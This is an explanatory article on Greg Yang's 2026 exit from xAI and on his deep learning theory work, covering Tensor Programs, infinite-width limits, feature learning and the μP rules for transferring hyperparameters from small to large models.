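# Greg Yang's January 2026 exit from xAI and the loss of his deep learning theory expertise

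## Who Greg Yang is, what xAI was, and the terms needed

Greg Yang is a mathematician and one of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. On 20 January 2026 he announced that he had Lyme disease and was stepping down to recover, but would remain an informal adviser, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026).

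Yang was the fourth of xAI's twelve founders to leave, and two more had followed by 11 February, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Founders leave AI companies fairly often, but Yang's exit also raised the question of what expertise xAI had lost. Most people who build large AI models find good training settings by experiment. Yang had spent years on Tensor Programs, a mathematical theory that predicts how very large networks behave. He and his colleagues used it to develop μTransfer (the first letter is the Greek mu), which helps a company that depends on expensive training runs by letting it choose a large model's settings by testing a small one.

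xAI had also advertised the connection. In its launch statement of July 2023, xAI (2023) listed μTransfer among the techniques its team had introduced. The list is a record of what the founders had done elsewhere, and it is no evidence of how xAI later trained its own models. Still, it makes it easy to see why people might treat Yang's leaving as a loss of know-how. What complicates the matter is that five Tensor Programs papers were already public by January 2023, months before xAI launched. Anyone could read them, so the loss, if there was one, lay in whatever Yang could do for xAI that the papers could not.

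### Harvard, Microsoft Research, xAI

Yang studied mathematics at Harvard and took two breaks from his studies. He became a DJ during the first and taught himself mathematics during the second, according to the chapter list of *Greg Yang* (2023), a three-hour interview by Timothy Nguyen on the podcast Cartesian Cafe. One chapter heading dates his wish to "make AGI happen" to 2012. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly the range of a human mind.

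His undergraduate project was in a different field, computational complexity, where a basic problem is to prove that one class of functions contains a function that another lacks. In *A Homological Theory of Functions*, Yang (2017) represented each class as a geometric shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives, and counted the holes in it. If adding some functions to a class changes the number of holes, the class did not already contain all of them. Yang used this to recover a classical result of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about parity, the question of whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. The result is that a rule that checks whether a polynomial is above or below zero cannot compute parity unless the polynomial has the highest possible degree. Yang already touched on machine learning in this paper by showing that the largest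 dimension in which a class has holes sets an upper limit, up to a constant factor, on how many examples one needs to learn an unknown function from that class.

Sources disagree about when he graduated. The podcast biography gives 2018, but Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *2016–2017 Student Prize Recipients* (2017) lists "Greg Ge Yang, class of 2017" as the recipient of a 5,000-dollar Hoopes Prize for a project with the same title as the paper. The paper is dated 7 April 2017 and gives a Harvard College address. 2017 is therefore better supported, although a class year on a prize list is not quite a degree record. If 2018 is wrong, it may come from the date of another award. Yang's GitHub profile (thegregyang) lists a 2018 honorable mention for the Morgan Prize, which is awarded for undergraduate research in mathematics.

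From Harvard he went to Microsoft Research. The podcast's chapter on how he got the job is titled "Two Fields Medalists are all you need", a play on the title of a famous machine learning paper (the Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics). If he started in the months after graduating in 2017, he stayed nearly six years. He was still there in spring 2023, according to the University of Sydney's *Greg Yang* page, which lists Microsoft Research in Redmond as his home institution for a visit from 21 March to 18 April. Musk had founded xAI on 9 March and it launched publicly on 12 July, so Yang probably moved between the visit and the launch.

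On his homepage during his time at xAI, Yang described his goal as a "Theory of Everything" for large-scale deep learning. He wanted the theory to show the best way to make networks bigger and to explain them well enough to guide work on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

### xAI in January 2026

*Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reports that the new company's website listed twelve men, including Musk. Most had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its London AI laboratory. The best-known hire at the time was Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, who co-authored the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used rule for updating a network during training. The company's stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe".

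xAI built Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them. The first version came out in November 2023 and the fourth in July 2025. In March 2025 the company merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where many people use the chatbot. The merged business had revenue of 3.2 billion dollars in 2025 and an operating loss of 6.4 billion.

Much of what xAI had to offer was computing power. It built its main site, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days and had it fully running in December 2024. Three weeks before Yang's announcement, it bought a third building in the area to raise its training capacity to nearly two gigawatts, and it was planning for at least a million graphics processors, the chips that do this computing. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, and the company took the names SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI in October.

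### One small network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A small one might estimate the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of dollars, from its floor area in tens of square metres and its distance from the city centre in kilometres. This network has three units between the inputs and the output. Each unit multiplies the area by one number and the distance by another, adds the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For a flat with area 5 and distance 3, a unit with the multipliers 1 and −1 passes on 5 − 3 = 2. The output multiplies each unit's value by another number and adds the three products.

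Those multipliers are the **weights**. Six go into the units and three come out, nine in all. Units that work side by side form a **layer**. The **width** of the network is the number of units in a layer, here three, and its **depth** is the number of successive layers, here two if the output is counted. The models behind Grok estimate the next fragment of a text instead of a rent, and their parts are arranged in a more complex way, but they are also made of layers of weights. Models of that kind have widths in the thousands and billions of weights.

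**Initialization** gives the network's weights their starting values, usually small random numbers. Training then runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, uses calculus to find which direction each weight should move to reduce that error, and moves each weight a step in that direction. The **learning rate** sets the size of the step.

A small example shows how much the learning rate matters. Suppose the true rent is 6, all three units give 2 for this flat, and the three outgoing weights start at 0.5 each. The first estimate is then 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3, which is 3 too low. If we keep the first layer fixed and train only the outgoing weights on this one flat to reduce the squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 24\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With three different learning rates, the estimates are as follows.

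| | $\eta$ = 0.001 | $\eta$ = 0.02 | $\eta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| After step 1 | 3.07 | 4.44 | 10.20 |
| After step 2 | 3.14 | 5.19 | 0.12 |
| After step 3 | 3.21 | 5.58 | 14.23 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, the estimate moves slowly toward 6. At 0.02, it covers most of the distance in three steps. At 0.1, each step overshoots by more than the one before, so the estimate never settles and training is said to diverge. This happens at any learning rate above 1/12, or about 0.083.

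The learning rate is a **hyperparameter**, a setting that people choose rather than one the network learns in training. The width, the depth, the spread of the starting weights and the number of examples used in each step are also hyperparameters. Choosing them is easy for the rent network, because a laptop can try all 625 combinations of four hyperparameters with five candidate values each.

That option isn't available with a large model, because one run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Colossus in its early form drew about 150 megawatts at peak. Thirty days at that rate would use 108 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which costs much less than the chips. If such a run diverges, as in the last column of the table, the company loses the machine time and probably misses its release date. A less obvious failure, closer to the first column, is a run that finishes but produces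 a mediocre model. Nobody can then tell whether the settings, the data or the design was to blame without paying for another run.

### Theory, and trial and error

Deep learning is the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers, and deep learning theory is the mathematical study of why these networks behave as they do. One old puzzle is why a network with far more weights than training examples does not just memorize the examples and fail on new ones. Another is how training changes as a network grows, which is the subject of Yang's best-known work.

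The rent network is simple enough to have its own theory. With $n$ units instead of three, each still with the value 2, every step multiplies the error by $1 - 8n\eta$, so training diverges whenever the learning rate is above $1/(4n)$. If an engineer tuned the three-unit version to a learning rate of 0.02 and kept that rate for 3,000 units, the error would grow 479-fold at every step. The formula gives the safe limit at that width, about 0.00008, before anyone trains a network that size. The starting weights would also cause trouble, because 3,000 of them at 0.5 each would put the first estimate at 300,000 dollars a month. Real starting weights are random, positive and negative, and partly cancel, but the first estimate still typically grows with the square root of the width.

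Without the formula, a careful engineer could still find the best learning rate at widths of 3, 30 and 300, notice that it falls tenfold each time, and extend the line. Much of the practical work of making models bigger is done this way, and the approach has a good record. Batch Normalization, a technique for keeping the values inside a network in a steady range and another item on xAI's launch list, spread because it worked, though researchers argued for years about why. The theory explains the slope of the line, which gives some warning of when the line will bend. It also reduces the number of training runs needed, which matters more as each run gets more expensive.

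The formula above holds only because the example is so simple. If the first layer trains too, the units no longer stay at 2. Their values shift with every step, which changes the right step for the outgoing weights, which in turn changes how the first layer should move. With more layers and more than one flat, an exact solution is soon out of reach. Rigorous results about realistic networks are scarce, and the Cartesian Cafe notes introduce Yang's as "rare!" He studied what happens as the width goes to infinity, where the effects of huge numbers of random weights average out and the calculation becomes manageable again.

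## 2017 to 2021: the theory of very wide neural networks at Microsoft Research

Theorists can often calculate how an infinitely wide network would behave, even though nobody can build one, by using two old results about large numbers of random quantities. The first, the law of large numbers, is that the average of many independent draws from one distribution gets close to that distribution's mean. The second, the central limit theorem, is that the sum of those draws, suitably scaled, approaches the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution even if the individual draws are not Gaussian. Much of Yang's work at Microsoft went into turning these two results into a method that works for almost any network.

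### One layer, with numbers

Take the rent network again, widen it to $n$ units that each have the value 2 for our flat, and put a second layer between those units and the output. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the $n$ values by $n$ random weights and adds up the results. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean), the variances of the $n$ terms add, and the variance of the sum is

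$$n \times s^2 \times 2^2 = 4ns^2.$$

With $s^2 = 1$, the variance is 12 at width 3 and 12,000 at width 3,000, so the typical size of the sum grows from about 3.5 to about 110. This square-root growth spoils the first estimate in a wide network. With $s^2 = 1/n$, the variance is 4 at every width. Common deep learning software uses this scaling by default.

Each unit in the second layer then outputs its sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Half of the sums are negative, so the average square of the outputs is 2, half of 4. If the later layers also have weights of variance $1/n$, the variance of the sums halves with each layer, from 4 to 2 to 1, and after ten layers it is 0.004, so the signal has almost disappeared. Weights of variance $2/n$ prevent this because the sums start at variance 8 and stay there, however many layers follow.

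The average square is exactly 2 only in an infinitely wide layer. In a real layer of width $n$, the average depends on the random weights and typically differs from 2 by about $4.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.45 at width 100 and 0.045 at width 10,000. Someone who treats the width as infinite ignores this error, and can then calculate what every later layer does.

### Tensor Programs and the Master Theorem

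By 2018 theorists had three bodies of results about wide networks. Radford Neal had shown in the mid-1990s that shallow random networks approach Gaussian processes, a type of random function defined below, and others had recently extended this to deep networks. A second body of work tracked signals layer by layer through random networks to find good starting weights. Yang had published on this with Samuel Schoenholz in 2017. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues found that very wide networks train like much simpler linear models. Each result covered particular architectures (arrangements of a network's parts), and a new architecture usually required a new paper. Yang (2019) warned in *Tensor Programs I* that at this rate theory would never catch up with practice.

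His way out was to prove things about the calculation and not about the architecture. On his homepage, Yang defined a **Tensor Program** informally as a composition of matrix multiplications and coordinatewise nonlinearities. In more detail, the program starts with some random vectors of length $n$, with one entry for each unit in a layer, and some random $n \times n$ matrices whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2/n$. It may then do three things, as often as it likes and in any order:

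- multiply a vector by one of the matrices or by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped)
- apply a function to one or more vectors, entry by entry
- average such a function over all $n$ entries to get a single number, which later steps can use.

The layer calculation above is a short program that multiplies by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero, and multiplies by another matrix. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, takes many more lines but uses the same kinds of steps. So does a whole training run, because the corrections to the weights are also products and entry-by-entry functions of vectors the program has already computed.

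The **Master Theorem** gives the infinite-width limit of any such program. If $h^1, \dots, h^k$ are vectors that the program produces and $\psi$ is any function that does not grow too fast, then as $n$ goes to infinity

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi(h^1_\alpha,\dots,h^k_\alpha)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\,\psi(Z^{h^1},\dots,Z^{h^k}).$$

The left side averages over the $n$ units of a real network, and $\alpha$ numbers the units. On the right, a random variable $Z$ replaces each vector and describes a typical unit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. In the layer example, $h$ is the vector of sums and $Z^h$ is a Gaussian with variance 4. If $\psi$ squares positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, the right side is 2.

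What makes the theorem useful is that simple rules produce the $Z$s, one line of the program at a time. If the program applies a function to a vector, apply the same function to its $Z$. If it multiplies a vector $x$ by a matrix, the new $Z$ is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}(Z^x)^2$, and if it multiplies two vectors $x$ and $y$ by the same matrix, the two new Gaussians have covariance $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,Z^xZ^y$. (Covariance measures how far two random quantities move together.)

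The last rule needs a correction when the program also uses the matrix's transpose. Suppose we multiply a random vector $v$ by a matrix $W$ whose entries have variance $1/n$, and then multiply the result by the transpose of $W$. Entry $\alpha$ of the final vector contains $v_\alpha$ times a sum of $n$ squared weights. Each squared weight averages $1/n$, so the sum is close to 1, and the entry is roughly $v_\alpha$ plus Gaussian noise. If the second matrix were random and independent of $W$, the entry would be only noise. The correction is needed at every training step, because the backward pass multiplies error signals by the transposes of the matrices used in the forward pass. Most of the difficulty in the series lies in this correction, and the papers differ mainly in how freely a program may use transposes.

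### Gaussian processes and the tangent kernel

*Tensor Programs I* deals with networks before any training, and its programs do not use transposes. Choosing random starting weights for the rent network amounts to choosing a random function from flats to rents. A **Gaussian process** is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its **kernel** is a function that takes two flats and returns the covariance of their estimated rents, which measures how much the estimates tend to move together. If the mean is zero, the kernel fully describes the process. Yang proved that networks of every standard architecture approach Gaussian processes as they get wider, and showed how to calculate the kernel.

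The new cases included recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and use the same matrix for each word. Older proofs assumed that each layer's matrix was random and independent of the values in the layer before, which is false when the same matrix produced those values. To check his result, Yang ran two sentences, seven and nine words long, through untrained recurrent networks with 1,000 units. Each network gave one number per word, 16 in all. Across 100 networks, the covariances of these numbers typically differed from the predicted values by less than a tenth. He also plotted the final outputs for the two sentences against each other for 100,000 random networks, and they fitted the predicted Gaussian. When he tested four architectures at widths from 32 to 8,192, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the width, as in the layer example. The approximation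 is therefore already good at widths that people use, at least for untrained networks.

Jacot and colleagues had gone further for simple layered networks and described training. Their **neural tangent kernel** measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. For each input, take the list of derivatives that give the effect of a small change in each weight on the output. The kernel for two inputs is the dot product of their lists:

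$$K(x, x') = \langle \nabla_w f(x), \nabla_w f(x') \rangle.$$

The rent network is an example. When we trained only its three outgoing weights, the derivatives were the values of the three units, which were 2 each, so the kernel for that flat paired with itself was $2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 = 12$. Each step multiplied the error by $1 - 24\eta$, where 24 is twice the kernel because differentiating the squared error gives a factor of 2. With $n$ units the kernel is $4n$, which is why the limit on the learning rate was $1/(4n)$. Dividing the output by $\sqrt{n}$ makes the kernel 4 at any width, so training diverges only above a learning rate of 1/4. The tangent kernel papers use this scaling in all layers after the first.

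Jacot and colleagues found two things about the infinite-width limit when all the layers train. The kernel no longer depends on which random weights the network started with, and it does not change during training. Each step on an example $x_t$ with the answer $y_t$ therefore changes the network's output for any input $x$ by a simple rule:

$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) - \eta\, K(x, x_t)\, \mathcal{L}'(f_t(x_t), y_t),$$

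where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the derivative of the error. Nothing inside the network appears in this formula except through the fixed $K$. This answered an old question of why gradient descent, which could in principle get stuck in a poor solution, manages to fit its training data. With a fixed and suitable kernel there is nowhere to get stuck.

In *Tensor Programs II*, Yang (2020) extended the finding about random starting weights to any standard architecture. Researchers often treated the matrices in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, which amounts to leaving out the transpose correction. Yang proved that this shortcut gives the right kernel if the output weights are random with mean zero, independent of all the others, and used nowhere else in the network. He also gave a small network that breaks this condition by averaging its last layer instead of using random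 output weights. For that network, the shortcut gives a mean of 0 for the first layer's error signals, but the true mean is 2.

Proving that the kernel stays fixed during training took longer because it required programs with unrestricted transposes. Yang and Littwin (2021) gave the proof in *Tensor Programs IIb* for the same broad range of architectures, holding the depth, the data and the number of training steps constant as the width grew.

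*Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) presented the unrestricted Master Theorem, along with results in random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries. The main random matrix result concerns how strongly a network stretches or shrinks small changes as they pass through it. If it stretches some directions a lot and flattens others, error signals reach the early layers badly distorted. Even extremely deep networks can train when all the stretching factors are near 1, and other researchers had used calculations of these factors to train a network with 10,000 layers. Those calculations assumed that a random network's weights and its internal values become independent, in a technical sense, as the width grows. Experiments supported the assumption, but Yang was the first to prove it. His proof covers any architecture, but only with random weights, not trained ones. To test the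 method, he also used it to re-derive two classical laws about random matrices, the semicircle law and the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Most of this was in a manuscript Yang had posted in early 2019. He admitted on his homepage that it was very dense, and he described the three numbered papers that followed as largely an effort to make the material readable.

In these years Yang also worked on adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a network give a wrong answer. An example is a photograph with a few imperceptibly altered pixels. A network has certified robustness if there is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a given size can change its answer. One way to get this guarantee, called randomized smoothing, is to classify many copies of the input with random noise added and take the most common answer. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang and five co-authors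 worked out which kinds of noise give the best guarantees against each kind of alteration. One of them, Edward Hu, also wrote the next Tensor Programs paper with Yang.

### Feature learning or a fixed kernel

The tangent kernel explains training well, but in its limit the units inside the network hardly change, and people don't want networks like that. A language model is useful because **pretraining**, the first round of training on a large body of text, builds internal representations that serve many other tasks. If those representations stay as random as they started, pretraining achieves nothing that carries over. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) called this a fatal weakness of the tangent kernel as a model of real networks. They set out to find every infinite-width limit that an ordinary layered network could have, and to see which of them learn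 features.

They described the options with a few exponents. In an **abc-parametrization** of a network of width $n$, each layer $l$ has two numbers, $a_l$ and $b_l$, and the network as a whole has one more, $c$:

- The weights that the network uses are $W^l = n^{-a_l} w^l$, where $w^l$ are the numbers that training adjusts.
- The starting values of $w^l$ are Gaussian with variance $n^{-2b_l}$.
- The learning rate is $\eta n^{-c}$, where $\eta$ does not depend on the width.

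The default in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, has $a_l = 0$ in every layer, $b_l = 0$ in the first layer and 1/2 in the others, and $c = 0$. The tangent kernel papers use $b_l = 0$ and $c = 0$, with $a_l = 0$ in the first layer and 1/2 in the others. Different choices can give identical training. For example, adding a number $\theta$ to every $a_l$ while subtracting $\theta$ from every $b_l$ and $2\theta$ from $c$ does not affect training.

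Many combinations are useless. If the learning rate is too large for the width, values inside the network or at its output grow without bound as the width increases, and the parametrization is unstable. If it is too small, the output does not change in any fixed number of steps, and the parametrization is trivial. Yang and Hu proved that every other parametrization falls into exactly one of two classes, a result they named the Dynamical Dichotomy. In the first class, the last hidden layer's values change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows, which is **feature learning**. In the second, the network's output follows the fixed-kernel rule above.

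A network with one hidden layer shows where the split comes from. The table gives rough sizes at width 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

| | Fixed kernel | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Typical outgoing weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change in each unit after one step | 0.01 | 1 |
| Resulting change in the output | 1 | 1 |
| Typical output before training | 1 | 0.01 |

Both networks learn, in that training changes their outputs by about 1. In the kernel case, 10,000 units each move by 0.01, and weights of size 0.01 carry the changes to the output. The changes all push the output the same way, so they add up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 even though no single unit has moved much. In the feature learning case, the outgoing weights are a hundred times smaller, so each unit has to move by about 1 to have the same effect, and a larger learning rate makes it move that far. As the width goes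 to infinity, the units in the kernel network stop moving. The last row shows a side effect of feature learning. Yang and Hu proved that any infinitely wide network that learns features must start with an output of exactly zero.

Feature learning is defined by what happens in the hidden units and kernel behavior by what happens to the output, so the dichotomy is not true by definition, and it can fail when the theorem's assumptions do not hold. For example, a linear network (one with no nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero) that has one hidden layer and trains only its first layer learns features and also follows a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu's proof covers two particular nonlinear functions, one of them a smooth function that can approximate that replacement step as closely as desired. They expected the result to hold more widely. The theorem also excludes in-between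 theories. Some researchers had hoped to repair the tangent kernel by adding higher-order terms to its rule, but no abc-parametrization has such a rule as its infinite-width limit.

Yang and Hu also proved that under the standard parametrization, which is PyTorch's default, deep networks have the same kind of ceiling on the learning rate as the rent network, proportional to $1/n$. At learning rates that low, the infinite-width limit is a fixed kernel, so widening a network under these defaults gradually removes its ability to learn features. The paper proposes the maximal update parametrization, μP, which lets every layer learn features as much as it can without instability (the rules for each layer come in the next section). Yang and Hu tested the learning rate prediction on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, using networks with two hidden layers. The largest workable learning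 rate fell in inverse proportion to the width under the standard parametrization but stayed the same under μP.

In 2023, *Tensor Programs IVb* extended the dichotomy from plain gradient descent to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which brought the theory closer to how companies train language models.

### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu tested the infinite feature learning network on two tasks. The first was Word2Vec, an early method for turning words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The network learns by predicting a word from the words around it. They trained it on two Wikipedia extracts, text8 (the first 100 million characters of a cleaned-up copy) and the larger fil9, with vocabularies of 71,291 and 142,276 words. They then tested it on analogy questions, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". The table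 shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, infinite width | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| μP, width 256 | 41.58 | 54.24 |
| μP, width 1,024 | 42.56 | 55.69 |
| μP, infinite width | 43.31 | 56.45 |

The zeros are less informative than the other rows because a fixed-kernel network keeps its random word lists and so picks an answer at random from the whole vocabulary. Yang and Hu could tell without an experiment that this would fail. In the other rows, accuracy rises with width and approaches the infinite network's score from below, so here the limit describes what real networks approach as they get wider. At width 1,024, accuracy is less than one percentage point below the infinite network's score.

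The second task was a fairer test of the kernel because the output weights carry over from pretraining, so even a fixed-kernel network can benefit from it. The task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. The network was first pretrained with MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task work well. It was then given one example each of five new characters and had to identify which of the five another drawing showed, so guessing would score 20%. The linear kernel network reached 41.68%. A μP network with a hidden layer of only eight units reached 64.54%, and wider ones came closer to the infinite μP network, which did better still. The infinite network was also linear but beat even kernel networks with nonlinear units, so on this task at least, learning features helped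 more than nonlinearity did.

Yang and Hu had little choice but to use linear networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than transformers. The Master Theorem gives a recipe for the infinite-width limit of any network, but following it can take an impractical amount of computation. For nonlinear networks, the computation generally grows exponentially or worse with the number of training steps, so they could check those predictions for only a few steps, against networks of width 1,024 and 4,096. A linear network with one hidden layer avoids this problem because its infinite-width limit behaves exactly like a finite network with a special starting point. Since replacing a language model with its infinite-width limit was impractical, the theory's practical use had to be in working out how to scale the finite networks that people could train.

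### Finite networks and long training runs

The theorems fix the number of training steps first and then let the width grow, but a real network has a fixed width and may train for hundreds of thousands of steps. This difference matters because small movements can add up over a long run. In the kernel column of the table above, each unit moves by 0.01 per step, so 100 steps in the same direction would move it by 1, and the kernel would no longer be fixed. Other researchers had already studied a simple model in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the width. Finite networks with standard settings clearly do learn features, because pretraining worked before μP existed.

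Yang and Hu replied that their claims about the standard parametrization concern the limit and so do not contradict what finite networks do. They also cited recent evidence that, for a given amount of computing, training a larger model for a shorter time works better, which would make wide networks and short runs the relevant case. They thought one could prove a version of the Master Theorem with explicit error bounds, which would let the training time grow with the width.

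The first answer is right, but accepting it means no longer claiming that the dichotomy directly describes a particular network. The second has become less convincing. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that developers had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text, and training runs have since become much longer for a model of a given size. The third was still a plan, not a theorem. None of the answers shows that a network of practical width stays close to its limit over a full training run. But choosing a large model's settings from a small one only requires the two to respond in the same way to the same settings, and Yang could test that by training networks of different widths and comparing them.

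## 2021 to 2022: tuning a small model to set up a large one

Yang made that comparison with Edward Hu and eight other researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI. They presented it at the NeurIPS conference as *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer* (2021) and published a fuller version as *Tensor Programs V* (2022). At least two of the researchers, Yang and Igor Babuschkin, who was then at OpenAI, later helped found xAI.

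Researchers at the time made conflicting assumptions about whether good settings carry over between model sizes. Those who wanted record results often tuned each size separately. Many others compared models of different sizes under identical settings, which is fair only if the best settings hardly change. Yang and colleagues tested this by training networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 under the standard parametrization, at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very badly, if it trained at all. They found the same problem in transformers trained on Wikitext-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles.

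Engineers had already found part of the answer by trial and error. In a 2024 guide to μP written with the chip company Cerebras, the research group EleutherAI plotted the published learning rates of GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher and other large language models against their widths. The rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to width, although the largest models deviate slightly from this pattern. Dividing the learning rate by the width and changing nothing else prevents the worst failures, but it also slows learning in some layers that had no problem.

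### What one Adam step does

Most companies train language models with Adam or a close variant. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whether its gradient is large or small.

Consider one unit in a hidden layer. It receives values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the $n$ units of the layer before and adds them up with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The gradient for $w_i$ is $g x_i$, where $g$ measures how the error responds to the unit's sum. On the first step Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient, so $w_i$ changes by $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g x_i)$, and the sum changes by

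$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta w_i\, x_i = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|.$$

All $n$ terms change the sum in the same direction, so if the values have a typical size of 1, the sum changes by about $\eta n$. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096. Before training, the sum has a typical size of 1 at both widths, so in the wider network a single step changes it by about four times its typical initial size. For a step to have the same effect at every width, $\eta$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

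This calculation uses the same example to take the step and to measure its effect. For a new example with values $x'_i$, the terms are proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,x'_i$, and some of them cancel. But training examples have a lot in common, so the average term is generally not zero, and the sum of the $n$ terms still grows in proportion to $n$.

With random starting weights, by contrast, the terms average zero and the sum grows only with the square root of $n$, as in the earlier layer calculation. Microsoft's 2022 blog post *µTransfer* describes two main insights behind μP. One is that updates need different scaling from random starting weights, because updates come from data and contain correlations that the starting weights lack. The other is that weights connected to a dimension of fixed size, such as a language model's vocabulary, need different rules from weights that join two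 wide layers.

### Rules for each layer

Yang and colleagues derived the full set of rules from three requirements that should hold throughout training:

- The values inside the network keep a typical size that does not depend on the width.
- The output does not grow with the width.
- Every layer's weights change as much as they can, as the width grows, without making training diverge.

The last requirement rules out the fixed kernel, and Yang and Hu had already proved that only one stable abc-parametrization updates every layer maximally. In 2022 the team added a version for Adam, which they derived by the kind of argument above. *Tensor Programs IVb* later formalized it.

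Input weights are the easy case because each unit in the first layer adds up the same number of inputs, two in the rent network, however wide the layer is. Their initial variance and Adam learning rate can therefore stay constant as the layer gets wider.

Hidden weights connect one wide layer to another. Their initial variance should be $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, because sums over the random initial weights grow with the square root of $n$. Their learning rate should be $\eta/n$ because the effect of an update grows in proportion to $n$.

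The output layer also adds up $n$ values, so its learning rate is $\eta/n$ too. But its weights have to start smaller than the hidden weights, with variance $1/n^2$ and a typical size of $1/n$. This is why the feature learning network of width 10,000 in the earlier table had output weights of 0.0001. Its units each move by about 1, so larger output weights would make the output blow up.

| μP, basic form | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
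|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | constant | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adam learning rate | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ | $\eta/n$ |
| Plain gradient descent learning rate | $\eta n$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ |

The standard parametrization has the same initial variances except for the output weights, which use $1/n$, and it applies one learning rate everywhere. (One passage in an appendix to *Tensor Programs V* gives $\eta n$ as the Adam rate for input weights, which is almost certainly a mistake because it contradicts the paper's own tables and the fixed size of Adam's steps.) Plain gradient descent has its own row because its steps depend on the size of the gradients. With such small output weights, the gradients in the layers below already shrink as $1/n$, so the hidden weights need no further reduction in learning rate, and the input weights need a larger rate to compensate.

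Transformers need one more change, to the attention formula. Each position in the text has a query and a key, both vectors of length $d$. The dot product of one position's query with another's key sets how much information passes between them. The usual formula divides this product by $\sqrt{d}$, which is right if queries and keys are unrelated, as they are before training. Training makes them correlated, and their product then grows in proportion to $d$, so μP divides by $d$ instead. If the network grows by adding more attention units ("heads") of the same size, as GPT-3's designers did, $d$ and the scaling stay the same.

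To separate the effects of these rules, EleutherAI trained two-layer transformers of several widths for ten steps, adding one rule at a time, and recorded the size of the values in each layer. Under the standard parametrization, the values grew in proportion to the width. Changing the hidden layers' initial variance prevented this at the start of training, but the values grew with width again after the first update. Lowering the hidden layers' learning rate corrected that, leaving only the output growing. Dividing the output by the square root of the width ratio controlled its growth only until the first few updates, while dividing by the full ratio worked throughout. The attention change made almost no difference, probably because ten steps were too few for queries and keys to line up.

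### The form with output multipliers

Under Adam, as under plain gradient descent, there is more than one way to write the same parametrization. A multiplier is a fixed number by which the network scales a set of weights whenever it uses them. If we multiply a layer's multiplier by some number $\theta$ and divide both the initial standard deviation of its weights and their Adam learning rate by $\theta$, training is unchanged, because the scaled weights start at the same size and each step changes them by the same amount.

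Applying this to the output weights with $\theta = 1/n$ changes their initial standard deviation from $1/n$ to 1 and their learning rate from $\eta/n$ to $\eta$.

| μP, multiplier form | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | constant | $1/n$ | constant |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1 | $1/n$ |
| Adam learning rate | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ | $\eta$ |

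Input and output weights now follow the same rules for starting values and learning rates, which is convenient because many language models use one matrix both to read words in and to score possible next words. Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) and Hyperparameter Transfer (μTransfer)*, the software the team released with its paper, uses this form. The form also matters for xAI because an output multiplier is part of the calculation a model performs. Anyone who publishes code to run the model has to include the multiplier but can keep the learning rates private.

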